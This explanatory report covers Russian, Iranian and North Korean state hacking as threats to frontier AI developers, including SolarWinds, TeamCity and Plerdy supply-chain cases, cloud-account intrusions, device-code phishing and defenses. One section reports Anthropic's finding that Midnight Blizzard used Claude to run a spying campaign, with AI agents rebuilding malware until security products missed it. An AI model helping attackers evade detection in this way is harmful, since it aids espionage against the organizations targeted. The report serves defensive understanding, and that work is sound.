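# Russian, Iranian and North Korean cyber programs as threats to AI developers

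## Which agencies run these programs, and what does an AI developer hold that they could want?

Russia, Iran and North Korea each run state hacking programs that spy on foreign governments and companies, steal from them or disrupt their work. Russian services collect intelligence and support the war in Ukraine, Iranian ones spy on and intimidate the government's enemies, and North Korean ones raise money for a country under heavy sanctions. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are a fairly new kind of target. They hold expensive research and sell services that many other organizations depend on.

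ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, called China the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to American networks, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. It described Russia as a persistent and advanced threat and North Korea's program as "sophisticated and agile". It said Iran's operators had succeeded against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania.

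### The agencies and their tasks

Russia divides its foreign hacking among three services. The SVR, the civilian foreign intelligence service, collects political, economic and scientific intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Services* (2025). Its hackers try to stay hidden inside a network for a long time. Most operations that observers link to them gathered information and did no damage, according to the CRS report *Russian Cyber Units* (2021).

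The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, runs more conspicuous operations. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of its cyber operations covers three units. Unit 26165 gathers intelligence and leaks stolen documents. Unit 74455 specializes in destructive attacks, especially on power grids and other infrastructure. Unit 29155 tried to murder the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. It has more recently added a cyber wing, made up mostly of young recruits, that British officials consider "ill-disciplined and haphazard".

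The FSB is Russia's domestic security service and the main successor to the Soviet KGB, but it increasingly works abroad. Its Centre 16 intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks, and its Centre 18 belongs to the counter-intelligence branch, according to the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023).

The division of work among the Russian services is loose. They compete for the president's favor, which the Congressional Research Service thinks encourages them to duplicate one another's work. The GRU is also not the only service that attempts sabotage. In July 2026 Britain and EU member states blamed FSB Centre 16 for a failed attack on Poland's power grid. The attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

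Iran's two main sponsors of hacking are the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force under the supreme leader's direct control, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, which belongs to the civilian presidency (CSIS, *Beyond Hacktivism*). SentinelLABS's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* distinguishes between hackers linked to the Guards' Intelligence Organization, who win the trust of particular people and then enter their cloud accounts, and those affiliated with the Cyber-Electronic Command, who look for industrial equipment left exposed to the internet. On the ministry's side, a group called MuddyWater spies and maintains access to networks, and one called Void Manticore destroys data and publishes what it steals.

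Iran's cyber operations have no single command. Rapid7, a security company, describes a mixture of state bodies, contractors, front entities and online personas. The contractors have reputations and revenue to protect, and Recorded Future (2024) judged US indictments and sanctions effective at putting pressure on them. The personas are fake activist groups. In March 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) seized four web domains that Iran's intelligence ministry had used for personas such as Handala. The ministry used the sites to claim credit for hacks, post stolen data and call for the killing of journalists, dissidents and Israelis.

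North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, directs the country's best-known hacking groups. Other state bodies send IT workers abroad, where they take jobs with foreign companies under false identities. ODNI treats the hackers and the workers as one threat and says they aim to evade sanctions, steal funds for the military and spy to fill gaps in the weapons programs. Cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year.

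### Why one group has many names

State-backed groups, which are hacking teams that work for a government agency or under its direction, rarely reveal what they call themselves, so each security company makes up a label for the activity it can see. SecurityWeek listed thirteen labels for the GRU's Unit 74455 besides "Sandworm", "APT44" and "Sandworm Relic".

Microsoft names groups after weather, using "Blizzard" for Russian groups, "Sandstorm" for Iranian ones and "Sleet" for North Korean ones. It uses "Storm" and a number for a cluster of activity it cannot yet place with high confidence. Google changed its system in July 2026, and the second word of a group's name is now "Relic" for Russia, "Ion" for Iran and "Neptune" for North Korea. Google still uses "UNC", short for "uncategorized", for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

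Names in different systems rarely match exactly because no two organizations see the same part of the threat landscape, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). For example, Microsoft's list places Labyrinth Chollima, a label used by the security company CrowdStrike, beside four separate North Korean groups. SentinelLABS points out that a name may also refer to a campaign, a persona, a malware family or a set of servers rather than a group. Microsoft and CrowdStrike now publish a joint table of equivalents, but Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says the companies are not trying to create a single standard.

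Four groups come up often enough to need one fixed name each.

| Name | Sponsor | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard | Russia, SVR | APT29, Cozy Bear, Nobelium; Google's ICE RELIC |
| Sandworm | Russia, GRU Unit 74455 | APT44; Microsoft's Seashell Blizzard; Google's SANDWORM RELIC |
| Star Blizzard | Russia, FSB Centre 18 | Callisto, COLDRIVER; Google's COLD RELIC |
| Sapphire Sleet | North Korea | Overlaps with BlueNoroff and UNC1069, which Google now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE |

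The last row holds a trap: Midnight Neptune is North Korean and Midnight Blizzard is Russian.

### How attribution works, and how it fails

Attribution is a judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators start with traces of the attackers, such as their malware, the servers that controlled it, and their internet addresses and working habits. They group incidents that share these traces and compare each group with older cases. Linking a group of incidents to a particular agency takes more evidence, and getting it often depends on intelligence or legal powers that only governments have. According to SentinelLABS's summary of the Handala case, US investigators cited shared infrastructure for publishing leaks, Iranian internet addresses and common methods across the personas.

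When a hacking group is attributed to an agency, the stated confidence matters as much as the agency named. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assesses that Star Blizzard is "almost certainly subordinate" to FSB Centre 18, which is about as firm as such statements get. The evidence linking Cavern Manticore to Iran's intelligence ministry is thinner. The security company Check Point made the link because the group's techniques and operations overlapped with those of two known groups. SentinelLABS rates confidence in the link as moderate because only one company has reported it.

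The tools used in an attack may not reveal who is behind it, because hackers copy, buy and borrow them. Criminals use a program called Lumma Stealer to steal passwords and other secrets from infected computers, and according to the UK government, Russia has used passwords stolen this way for espionage around the world. Russian intelligence services have also directed criminals to collect intelligence for them. A company that finds Lumma Stealer on an employee's laptop can't tell from that alone whether the passwords will end up with a criminal or a spy.

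Some attackers plant false clues, as Sandworm did when it posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers while sabotaging the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Iran more often hides behind fake activists. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into equipment at American water systems in 2023 and presented the attack as a protest against Israel. The US Treasury later sanctioned six officials of the Guards' Cyber-Electronic Command for directing it, as CSIS recounts.

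Analysts can also overcorrect and see a government behind every hostile channel. An independent hacker may sell access to a state operator, or a state persona may boast about somebody else's break-in, but neither proves that the two belong to the same organization. Russian operations are often easier to attribute to the country than to a specific agency, because the agencies "often conduct similar operations on the same targets", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2022).

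### What an AI developer holds

An AI developer's distinctive asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. RAND (2024) called the weights the "crown jewels" because they condense everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, which a thief would not have to pay. To run the copy, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

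The weights of an unreleased model are more attractive still, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that hacking groups linked to all three states already use AI agents in their attacks. A stronger model would therefore be of some practical use to them.

Training methods and source code are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, and a developer can watch for a transfer of that size. A description of the architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND put it, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. The same is true of many research ideas.

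The remaining assets are similar to those of any large software company. Customers send a developer their documents, program code and private questions, so a spy who wants to read a ministry's drafts might look for them at its AI supplier. The developer controls large clusters of specialized chips, which an intruder could use for other work or shut down. It also has bank accounts, a payroll and code-signing certificates, which prove to a user's computer which company released a program. An attacker with a certificate's private key can make a malicious program look like the developer's own.

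Those keys usually sit close to the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into released software. When an engineer approves a small fix to a phone app, for example, the pipeline assembles the new version, tests it, signs it and sends it to the app store with little human help. To do this, it has to hold powerful passwords and keys. Much of the code passing through it comes from strangers, in the form of packages, which are reusable code that developers install instead of writing their own. A programmer whose app has to convert times between Tokyo and New York will probably install a package that already does it. Developers get these packages from public stores called registries, and npm is one of the largest.

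Staff accounts give access to most of the rest. Developers, like other companies, keep mail, files and source code in shared cloud services, where each organization has a separate area, called a tenant, and sees only its own users and files. After an employee signs in, the service issues an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use the account without the password. This lets a phone fetch new mail without asking its owner to log in again. A thief who copies the token can often use the account without the password too.

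A single account can expose an organization's relationships and internal discussions, SentinelLABS notes, and an intruder can use it to impersonate its owner and reach colleagues. A fake employee gets an account without hacking anything, which is why ODNI sees North Korea's growing use of insiders as a threat even to companies with strong defenses. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, said that many of the controls that matter most for protecting frontier AI, such as access limits and continuous monitoring, are the foundations of all cybersecurity.

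### Four kinds of harm

Theft of secrets covers model weights, research, unreleased products and customers' data. The company still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for months, and it cannot make the stolen information secret again. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Theft of money is simpler and is usually noticed sooner. The thieves may target the developer's own funds, the wages it pays to a worker using a false identity, or the cryptocurrency of an employee whose computer they reach. While looking for money, they may also come across valuable research.

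Sabotage means destroying data, disabling machines or secretly altering something so that it no longer works as it should. Attackers could wipe an AI developer's servers and interrupt its service, or tamper with a model or its training data. RAND's study did not cover a model's integrity or availability, so its advice on protecting weights from theft addresses only part of this danger.

An attacker may also use a developer mainly as a route to its customers. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust. Hackers already take this kind of interest in software makers. From September 2023, the SVR's hackers exploited a flaw in TeamCity, which many companies use to run their build pipelines, on a large scale, according to US, Polish and British agencies in CISA's *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*.

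In early 2026 MuddyWater broke into the Israeli operation of an American software company with defense and aerospace customers. SentinelLABS would call this a software supply-chain compromise only if there were evidence that the intrusion had affected customers, builds, updates or distribution. Its analysts were also cautious about motive, since MuddyWater's wider campaign began before the US and Israeli strikes on Iran and the timing does not establish what the access was originally for. Once the war started, the hackers could have used the same access to keep spying, move on to the customers or cause damage.

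## How has Russia attacked through software suppliers?

Russia's best-known attack through a supplier began at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organizations manage their internal networks. Many of the largest US companies and much of the federal government used Orion. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the SVR. Russia had already denied any connection, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters.

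### How the SolarWinds operation worked

SolarWinds could not establish how the hackers got in. Its *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, gives three likely routes: a flaw in another company's product that was unknown to its maker, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. The date of entry is also uncertain. By January 2021 the company had traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May it had evidence that the hackers had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, reading staff email and collecting files that probably included Orion's source code.

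In October 2019 the hackers sent test code to customers in an Orion update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They were testing whether they could add something to the product without alerting its developers. Nobody noticed, and they waited about four months before using the method in a real attack.

The real attack started on February 20, 2020, according to the timeline in SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. The hackers had put a program, later named Sunspot, on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that when an Orion build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in for the hackers, and restored the original when the build ended. Sunspot also checked that the swap would not cause an error, since a failed build would have prompted developers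 to investigate.

The hackers left the stored source code unchanged and the backdoor existed only in the finished product, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. SolarWinds then signed the product and sent it out through its normal update process, Krebs on Security reported. Customers received the altered versions between March and June 2020. The hackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June, but the copies that customers had already received stayed in place.

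Once installed, the backdoor tried to contact a server that the hackers controlled. The hackers then chose only a few customers for further malware. They broke into several US agencies, including the Treasury and Commerce departments. They worked through servers in the United States and made their traffic resemble normal network activity. The SVR has also broken into Microsoft 365 cloud accounts.

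SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, 2020, after missing two possible warnings. Two customers had separately asked for help with suspicious activity. In one case, SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security companies investigated but did not find the cause.

### Why 18,000 downloads led to about 100 victims

The most often quoted figure, 18,000, is the maximum number of customers who downloaded an altered version of Orion. SolarWinds did not say how many installed it. Some never did, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. The hackers followed up on only a very small proportion of the remaining customers.

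SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers were actually hacked through the backdoor, based on a sample of DNS data, the records computers create when they look up internet addresses. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, while early reports put the number of victims above 250, according to SecurityWeek. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's. Neither figure covers everything these hackers did in 2020, since CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* said investigators were also looking at ways in that did not involve Orion.

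The hackers probably held back because every further break-in would have given somebody another chance to discover the backdoor, and because a spy agency has little use for the secrets of most companies that manage a network. They went on to break into fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who downloaded the update, but a company with secrets worth stealing, such as an AI developer, would have been much more likely to be among them.

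### Build servers at dozens of companies

In 2023 the SVR again broke into build servers, this time at many companies that used JetBrains's TeamCity software. CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Exploiting JetBrains TeamCity CVE Globally*, issued jointly by US, Polish and British agencies in December 2023, warned that control of such a server can give an intruder a company's source code and signing certificates. The intruder can also alter software during a build, as the SVR did at SolarWinds.

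The agencies knew of a few dozen compromised companies in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, and more than a hundred compromised devices, but assumed there were others. The victims included an energy trade association, hosting companies and makers of software for billing, medical devices and video games. They had little in common except a TeamCity server that was accessible from the internet and lacked the latest patch. JetBrains had released the patch in mid-September, and the SVR began its attacks later that month. The agencies concluded that the SVR had chosen its victims opportunistically.

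The hackers moved from the TeamCity servers into the rest of each network, stole passwords and installed backdoors for long-term access. In several cases they hid a backdoor inside a program the company might expect to see, such as the monitoring tool Zabbix, the antivirus program Webroot or a Microsoft tool for analyzing builds. Their main backdoor communicated through Microsoft OneDrive and Dropbox and hid the data in image files, so its traffic could pass for ordinary use of cloud storage.

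The agencies did not think the SVR had used this access to reach the software makers' customers, and judged that it was "likely still in the preparatory phase". The warning may have cut a larger operation short, or the SVR may not have found a product worth altering. Either way, the campaign shows that the SVR was still interested in build servers after SolarWinds.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Attacks like the one on SolarWinds are still uncommon. Vanderlee and Carrera wrote in Google's *Batten Down Your Packages* (2026) that tampering with a company's source code or update system "remains rare". Their examples from 2025 and early 2026 include attacks on DAEMON Tools and the text editor Notepad++, and they attribute none to Russia. Most of the largest recent supply-chain attacks went through open-source packages instead, including one by North Korean hackers on the npm package axios. ESET's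 *APT Activity Report* (2026), which covers April to September, puts its supply-chain section under North Korea, and its Russian sections deal with other kinds of attack.

A Russian case came to light in November 2026. Plerdy, a Ukrainian company, records how people use its customers' websites. Customers add Plerdy's tracking script to their pages, and each visitor's browser loads the script from Plerdy. Between August 27 and September 3, hackers added their own code to the script. Visitors' browsers loaded the altered version automatically, without customers having to install an update.

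Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* that thousands of websites, most of them in Ukraine, use Plerdy. The hackers' code may have reached visitors to hundreds of sites, including those of the Ukrainian military and drone manufacturers. The code identified each visitor's phone and tried to exploit known flaws in older software. On some iPhones, it could take messages, passwords and photos. Fully updated phones were safe, and investigators do not know how many other phones the hackers broke into.

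The French security company Sekoia published the case in *Poisoned Source* and linked it, with moderate to high confidence, to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR's hacking group. InternetUA's *Дослідники виявили, як розвідка рф зламувала смартфони через сайти* (2026) summarized Sekoia's three reasons: one of the hacked sites held traces of an earlier operation by the group, the method resembled a 2024 campaign against Mongolian government websites, and the choice of victims centered on Ukraine. This is weaker than a formal government attribution. The iPhone hacking tools add little to the evidence because Helme (2026), in *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites*, had found cryptocurrency thieves using the same kit a month earlier.

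### What a compromised supplier could reach at an AI developer

None of these accounts describes an attack on the systems that train AI models, so the table below is an inference from what each kind of software normally does. The details will differ between companies.

| Supplier's product | Its normal job | What a hidden change might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | Assembles, tests and signs the company's software | Source code, signing keys and the apps that customers install |
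| Cluster management software and chip drivers | Run training jobs across thousands of chips | Training code, data and model weights, as well as the training run itself |
| Monitoring software | Collects readings from servers and network equipment | A map of the network and often passwords for the machines on it |
| Security software | Inspects laptops and servers for malware | Most files on those machines, and the alerts that would reveal an intruder |
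| Website scripts | Measure how visitors use a site | The browsers of customers and employees |

Monitoring software is the closest match to Orion. It has to connect to many machines, so an administrator may give it broad access and expect it to run everywhere. France's cybersecurity agency linked Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence (GRU) group behind the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017, to a series of intrusions involving the monitoring software Centreon. SecurityWeek reported that the agency did not say whether this was a supply-chain attack. Centreon said that the hackers had breached only an old open-source version and that its commercial customers were unaffected.

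Vanderlee and Carrera describe a criminal group that planted password-stealing code in open-source packages in early 2026. At some victims, the group tried to move from compromised AI software into the wider network. It sold what it stole or worked with extortion gangs, so the case shows that attackers have tried this route but not that Russia intends to.

A hidden change to software on a training cluster would be serious, but it would not automatically give the attacker the model weights, because they are so large. A quiet channel like the one in the TeamCity campaign is better suited to stealing passwords, source code and research notes. The attacker might later use the passwords to get the weights out faster.

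### Does careful updating protect a company?

Security teams usually tell people to install updates promptly, get them from the official source and check the signature. Orion customers who did all this in the spring of 2020 installed the backdoor, while those who ignored the update avoided it. The signature was genuine because the hackers had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it. It showed only that the file came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since signing.

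Delaying updates would leave companies exposed to attacks like the TeamCity campaign. JetBrains' patch would have kept the SVR out, and companies had perhaps two weeks to install it before the attacks began. The Plerdy case also supports prompt updating, at least for the people visiting the websites. For most companies, known flaws are a much more common danger than a poisoned update from an established supplier.

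Vanderlee and Carrera recommend holding back new npm packages for at least 24 hours, because other people tend to discover tampering with open-source packages quickly. That delay would not have helped against the Orion backdoor, which went unnoticed for almost nine months. Tampering can also be too brief for an occasional check to catch. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes attackers who altered the settings of the software company AOMEI's update servers only in short bursts.

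Reproducible builds address the weakness that Sunspot exploited. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so two teams can build the program separately and compare the results. At SolarWinds, comparing a clean build with the one that Sunspot had altered would have revealed a difference. After the attack, the company adopted a similar check. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

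This check fails if an intruder adds a backdoor to the stored source code, because every build will contain it and they will all match. It also doesn't prevent theft, so it would not have stopped the SVR from copying code or certificates from a TeamCity server. Customers can't rebuild a closed-source product, so the supplier has to do the comparison.

Isolating build servers makes them harder to break into and harder to stay inside. Companies can keep them off the public internet, which would have blocked the SVR's route into TeamCity. They can also run each build on a fresh machine and erase it afterward. This would have removed Sunspot, which had to stay on a build server until the next Orion build. The hackers would then have needed to infect the template for new machines or the system that controls them. TeamCity is such a system, and erasing the machines under it would not remove an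 intruder from TeamCity itself.

An AI developer can use this defense for its own software, but it has to trust that its suppliers do the same. It can limit outgoing traffic without their help, usually by listing the addresses that a server needs to contact and blocking all others. A monitoring server has little reason to contact an unfamiliar address, and the Orion case is good evidence that blocking such contact works. SolarWinds said the backdoor could not have affected customers whose Orion servers had no internet access, even if they had installed it.

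Limiting outgoing connections would have been less effective against the TeamCity hackers at any company that let its servers use OneDrive or Dropbox. A strict list of allowed services would exclude both for a build server that does not need them, but someone has to maintain the list and refuse convenient exceptions. These limits also protect mainly against spying, because a hidden change designed to damage a training run could contain its instructions and never need to connect to an outside server.

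## How does Russia break into cloud accounts?

Russian hackers often enter a cloud account by signing in as its owner. They guess a password, forge or steal an access token, or trick an employee into approving their login. Microsoft (2024) said the SVR hackers who read its executives' email had not exploited any vulnerability in its products.

### Why a sign-in can be worth more than a software flaw

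Attackers can use an employee's stolen sign-in even on a fully updated system, whereas a software flaw stops being useful once the victim installs the patch. The sign-in lets them open whatever the employee can open, from anywhere in the world. They may not need any malware, so antivirus software may have nothing to find.

A hacker who steals an employee's access can reach only what that employee can reach, and the company can cancel the access once it notices the theft. Hackers therefore prefer administrators' accounts, and they often add a second way in before anyone finds the first.

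Most companies also ask for a second factor, such as a code from the employee's phone, before the service issues an access token. The service often issues a refresh token too, which the device can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee to sign in again. The second factor protects only the sign-in, so someone who copies or forges a token doesn't need it.

### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds intrusions

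Many organizations run their own sign-in server, which their cloud services rely on. An employee gives a password and a second factor to the server, which writes a short statement identifying the employee and signs it with a secret key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the employee in.

At some of the organizations that the SVR entered in 2020, many of them through SolarWinds' Orion update, the hackers gained administrator rights on the internal network and stole this key. They could then sign in to Microsoft 365 as anyone in the organization without a password or a second factor (Burns, McWhirt and colleagues, *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452*, 2021). The cloud service did not check with the sign-in server that it had issued the statement (CISA, *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, 2021).

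Shared sign-in relies on the sign-in server being secure, and at these organizations it no longer was. No patch could fix this because, as NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) points out, the technique does not depend on a flaw in the design of shared sign-in.

The hackers used the forged sign-ins to set up longer-lasting access. They added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail, so they could collect it without posing as an employee. Burns and colleagues also list a method in which the attacker registers their own sign-in server and makes the victim's cloud service trust it. Burns and colleagues add that the group targeted companies that manage cloud services for others, since these companies can hold administrator rights in their customers' tenants.

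A forged sign-in leaves a record at the cloud service but none on the organization's own server, so investigators can find it by comparing the two sets of records. They have to do this before the cloud records are deleted, and CISA warned that Microsoft's standard licenses kept audit records for only 90 days. The Orion backdoor went unnoticed for almost nine months, so some victims had probably lost the records of the first forged sign-ins.

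### The intrusion into Microsoft

In late November 2023, the SVR's Midnight Blizzard group began a password spray against Microsoft, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft, the group targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts to avoid locking them. It also sent its traffic through home internet connections, so the attempts appeared to come from ordinary users.

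One of the guessed passwords opened an account in an old Microsoft test tenant, and the account had no second factor. From there the hackers found and took over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in the corporate tenant, where Microsoft's employees keep their mail.

An application here is a program with its own identity and permissions, such as a scheduling tool that can read every employee's calendar. It can sign in with its own credentials, so no person has to pass a second login check. The hackers created several more applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the old test application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. If Microsoft had closed only the account with the guessed password, the new applications could have kept working.

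The hackers took emails and attachments from a "very small percentage" of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first, they were looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft discovered them on January 12, 2024, about six weeks after the attack began, by reviewing records of mailbox access.

A week later, Microsoft had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code, AI systems or customers' systems. But Microsoft (2024) reported that by March the group had reached some source code and internal systems, and was using information from the stolen mail to try to get into others. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers. In February, after Microsoft had exposed them, the hackers increased some parts of the attack, such as password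 sprays, as much as tenfold.

Microsoft also runs Azure, the cloud service where OpenAI and other AI developers train and run models. Microsoft said in its March update that there was still no evidence that the hackers had compromised customer-facing systems it hosted, and it did not mention AI systems. A developer might have been more exposed through its emails to Microsoft. If an engineer had included a key in an email asking for technical help, the hackers could have found it in a Microsoft mailbox, and the developer's own defenses would not have prevented that.

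Microsoft said its current rules would require a second factor if the same team set up the test tenant today, but the old tenant had stayed as it was. AI developers have had less time to accumulate forgotten systems, though a company that grows quickly and runs many experiments may still leave plenty of test accounts behind.

### Device-code phishing

Device-code phishing tricks a person into approving a sign-in that the attacker started on another device. It exploits a sign-in method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code instead of asking for a password, and the owner types the code into a web page on a phone or laptop to approve the sign-in.

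Microsoft (2025) described a campaign of this kind by a group it calls Storm-2372, which it linked to Russian interests with moderate confidence. The campaign had run since August 2024, and its targets included governments, technology companies and universities. A victim would typically have seen the following:

1. Somebody prominent in the victim's field gets in touch on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, and the two exchange friendly messages.
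2. An email invites the victim to an online meeting and gives a meeting ID.
3. The link in the email leads to Microsoft's real sign-in page, which asks for a code. The victim enters the meeting ID.
4. The victim signs in as usual, with a password and a second factor if the account requires one.

The meeting ID was really a code the attacker had requested from Microsoft. When the victim entered it and signed in, they approved the attacker's session, and Microsoft issued the tokens to the attacker.

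The second factor does not stop this because the victim completes it for the attacker. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains that nothing ties the code to the session that requested it. Checking the web address does not help either, since the address is genuine. Microsoft's page asks users to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect, which may alert the victim, but someone about to join a Teams meeting may see nothing odd in a request to sign in to a Microsoft product.

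Once inside an account, Storm-2372 searched the victim's messages for words such as "password", "secret" and "admin". It also used the stolen account to send device-code links to the victim's colleagues. In February 2025 it began registering its own devices in victims' tenants, which gave it a longer-lasting kind of token.

An intruder who has registered a device is harder to remove. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) summarizes research by the security company Huntress on an operation that added 468 devices at 305 organizations in November 2026. Deleting the device removed the intruder, but changing the victim's password did not, because the device's token did not depend on the password.

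Device-code phishing is no longer good evidence of a Russian operation. A service called EvilTokens sold it to criminals for $1,500 plus $500 a month, and its customers broke into more than 12,000 inboxes in about seven months, IntelFusions reported. Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* in September 2026 that it had helped disrupt the service.

### Midnight Blizzard's use of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described hackers who had used its Claude models to run much of a spying campaign. Anthropic calls them GTG-20006 and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard. Part of that reporting comes from Microsoft, which traced some of the same activity to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

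Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the hackers had targeted, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defense companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organizations that the hackers only scanned or planned to attack. In the part of the campaign aimed at Microsoft 365 accounts, the hackers stole email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college.

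They broke in mainly through a form of device-code phishing, which they managed with a tool called "Embassy Kit". They used AI to set up the phishing, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and automatically register their own devices in victims' tenants.

The hackers also targeted travelers. They broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed the settings that direct guests' devices to websites. Guests who connected could be sent to the hackers' servers, which offered malware for Windows, Android or iPhone. The hackers combined what they took from the devices with the hotels' guest records to choose further targets, and were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

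In the theft closest to an AI company's business, the hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking the system apart and learned how it worked, who supplied the parts and what product its maker planned to announce next. Anthropic said the hackers appeared particularly interested in AI vision software. The theft shows that the SVR will steal AI technology that matters to the war in Ukraine. It is weaker evidence that the agency wants general-purpose models.

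The hackers had AI agents test their malware against security products, then change and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders write them, "at least in theory". This threatens defenses that rely on recognizing known malicious files. It matters less for cloud accounts, because a company could have stopped this form of phishing by blocking device codes, however often the hackers rebuilt their malware.

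Anthropic had an unusual view of the campaign because the hackers were using its service. It caught one group that relied on Claude but, as Martin notes, did not publish broader figures on misuse, so the case can't show how common such operations are.

### How one breach leads to the next

The FSB-linked group Star Blizzard, which Google calls COLD RELIC, uses what it steals from one organization to deceive people at another. Google's *COLD RELIC* (2026) describes an example involving two unnamed American organizations.

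In the first break-in, in late 2025, the hackers had stolen the password of an administrator with full control of the organization's Google accounts (Markovic, 2026, *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone*). They connected through a home internet address near the administrator so the login would not seem to come from impossibly far away. The account's second factor was a prompt on the administrator's phone, which the hackers sent repeatedly until the administrator approved it.

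The hackers downloaded the organization's entire cloud drive and its staff lists. They also read the security logs to learn what the defenders could see, and deleted alerts about the break-in. Some employees had saved passwords in the drive, which let the hackers into other accounts, including personal ones that the employer did not monitor.

The hackers kept their access for several months. They had added their own passkeys, which are sign-in keys stored on a device. These kept working after the organization reset passwords and ended open sessions. Security specialists recommend passkeys because they are hard to phish, but they don't keep out a hacker who has enrolled one.

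In 2026, someone posing as an employee of one organization contacted a person at another through an encrypted messaging app. After some conversation, the impostor sent links that stole the person's Microsoft login and tokens, then opened documents on the subject they had been discussing. The hackers registered their own second-factor device and took large amounts of data from the victim's cloud storage, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*.

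After losing access to the first organization, the hackers kept writing to its staff and contacts, posing as its employees. An organization that has removed an intruder may therefore need to warn its outside contacts.

Other Russian groups misuse Google's sign-in features. Google's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) describes three groups that mostly try to take over personal accounts. They target people at universities and think tanks in Europe and the United States, and at European governments and defense companies. The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026) summarizes their methods.

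UNC6293, which Google considers part of Midnight Blizzard, poses as US State Department officials and usually writes to fewer than five people at a time. It asks them to create and send back an app password, a separate password that Google offers for older programs that cannot handle a second factor. In June 2026 it also asked people to log in to a real service and send back the web address or code that appeared afterward, which was enough to get into the account.

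UNC5976 works on a larger scale. Starting in March 2026, it set up at least 12 websites that imitated file-sharing services. Each site had a "Continue with Google" button that led to Google's real login page. After the visitor signed in, the hackers' software collected the token. Google shut the sites down, and the group moved its pages to other hosting companies. The third group, UNC7005, took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own devices to them.

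### Which defenses help?

No single control covers all of these methods.

| Method | Control | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | A second factor on every account, including test accounts | A user may approve a prompt that the attacker caused |
| Repeated prompts and fake login pages | Hardware keys or passkeys | The victim signs in on the real site, or the thief already has a token |
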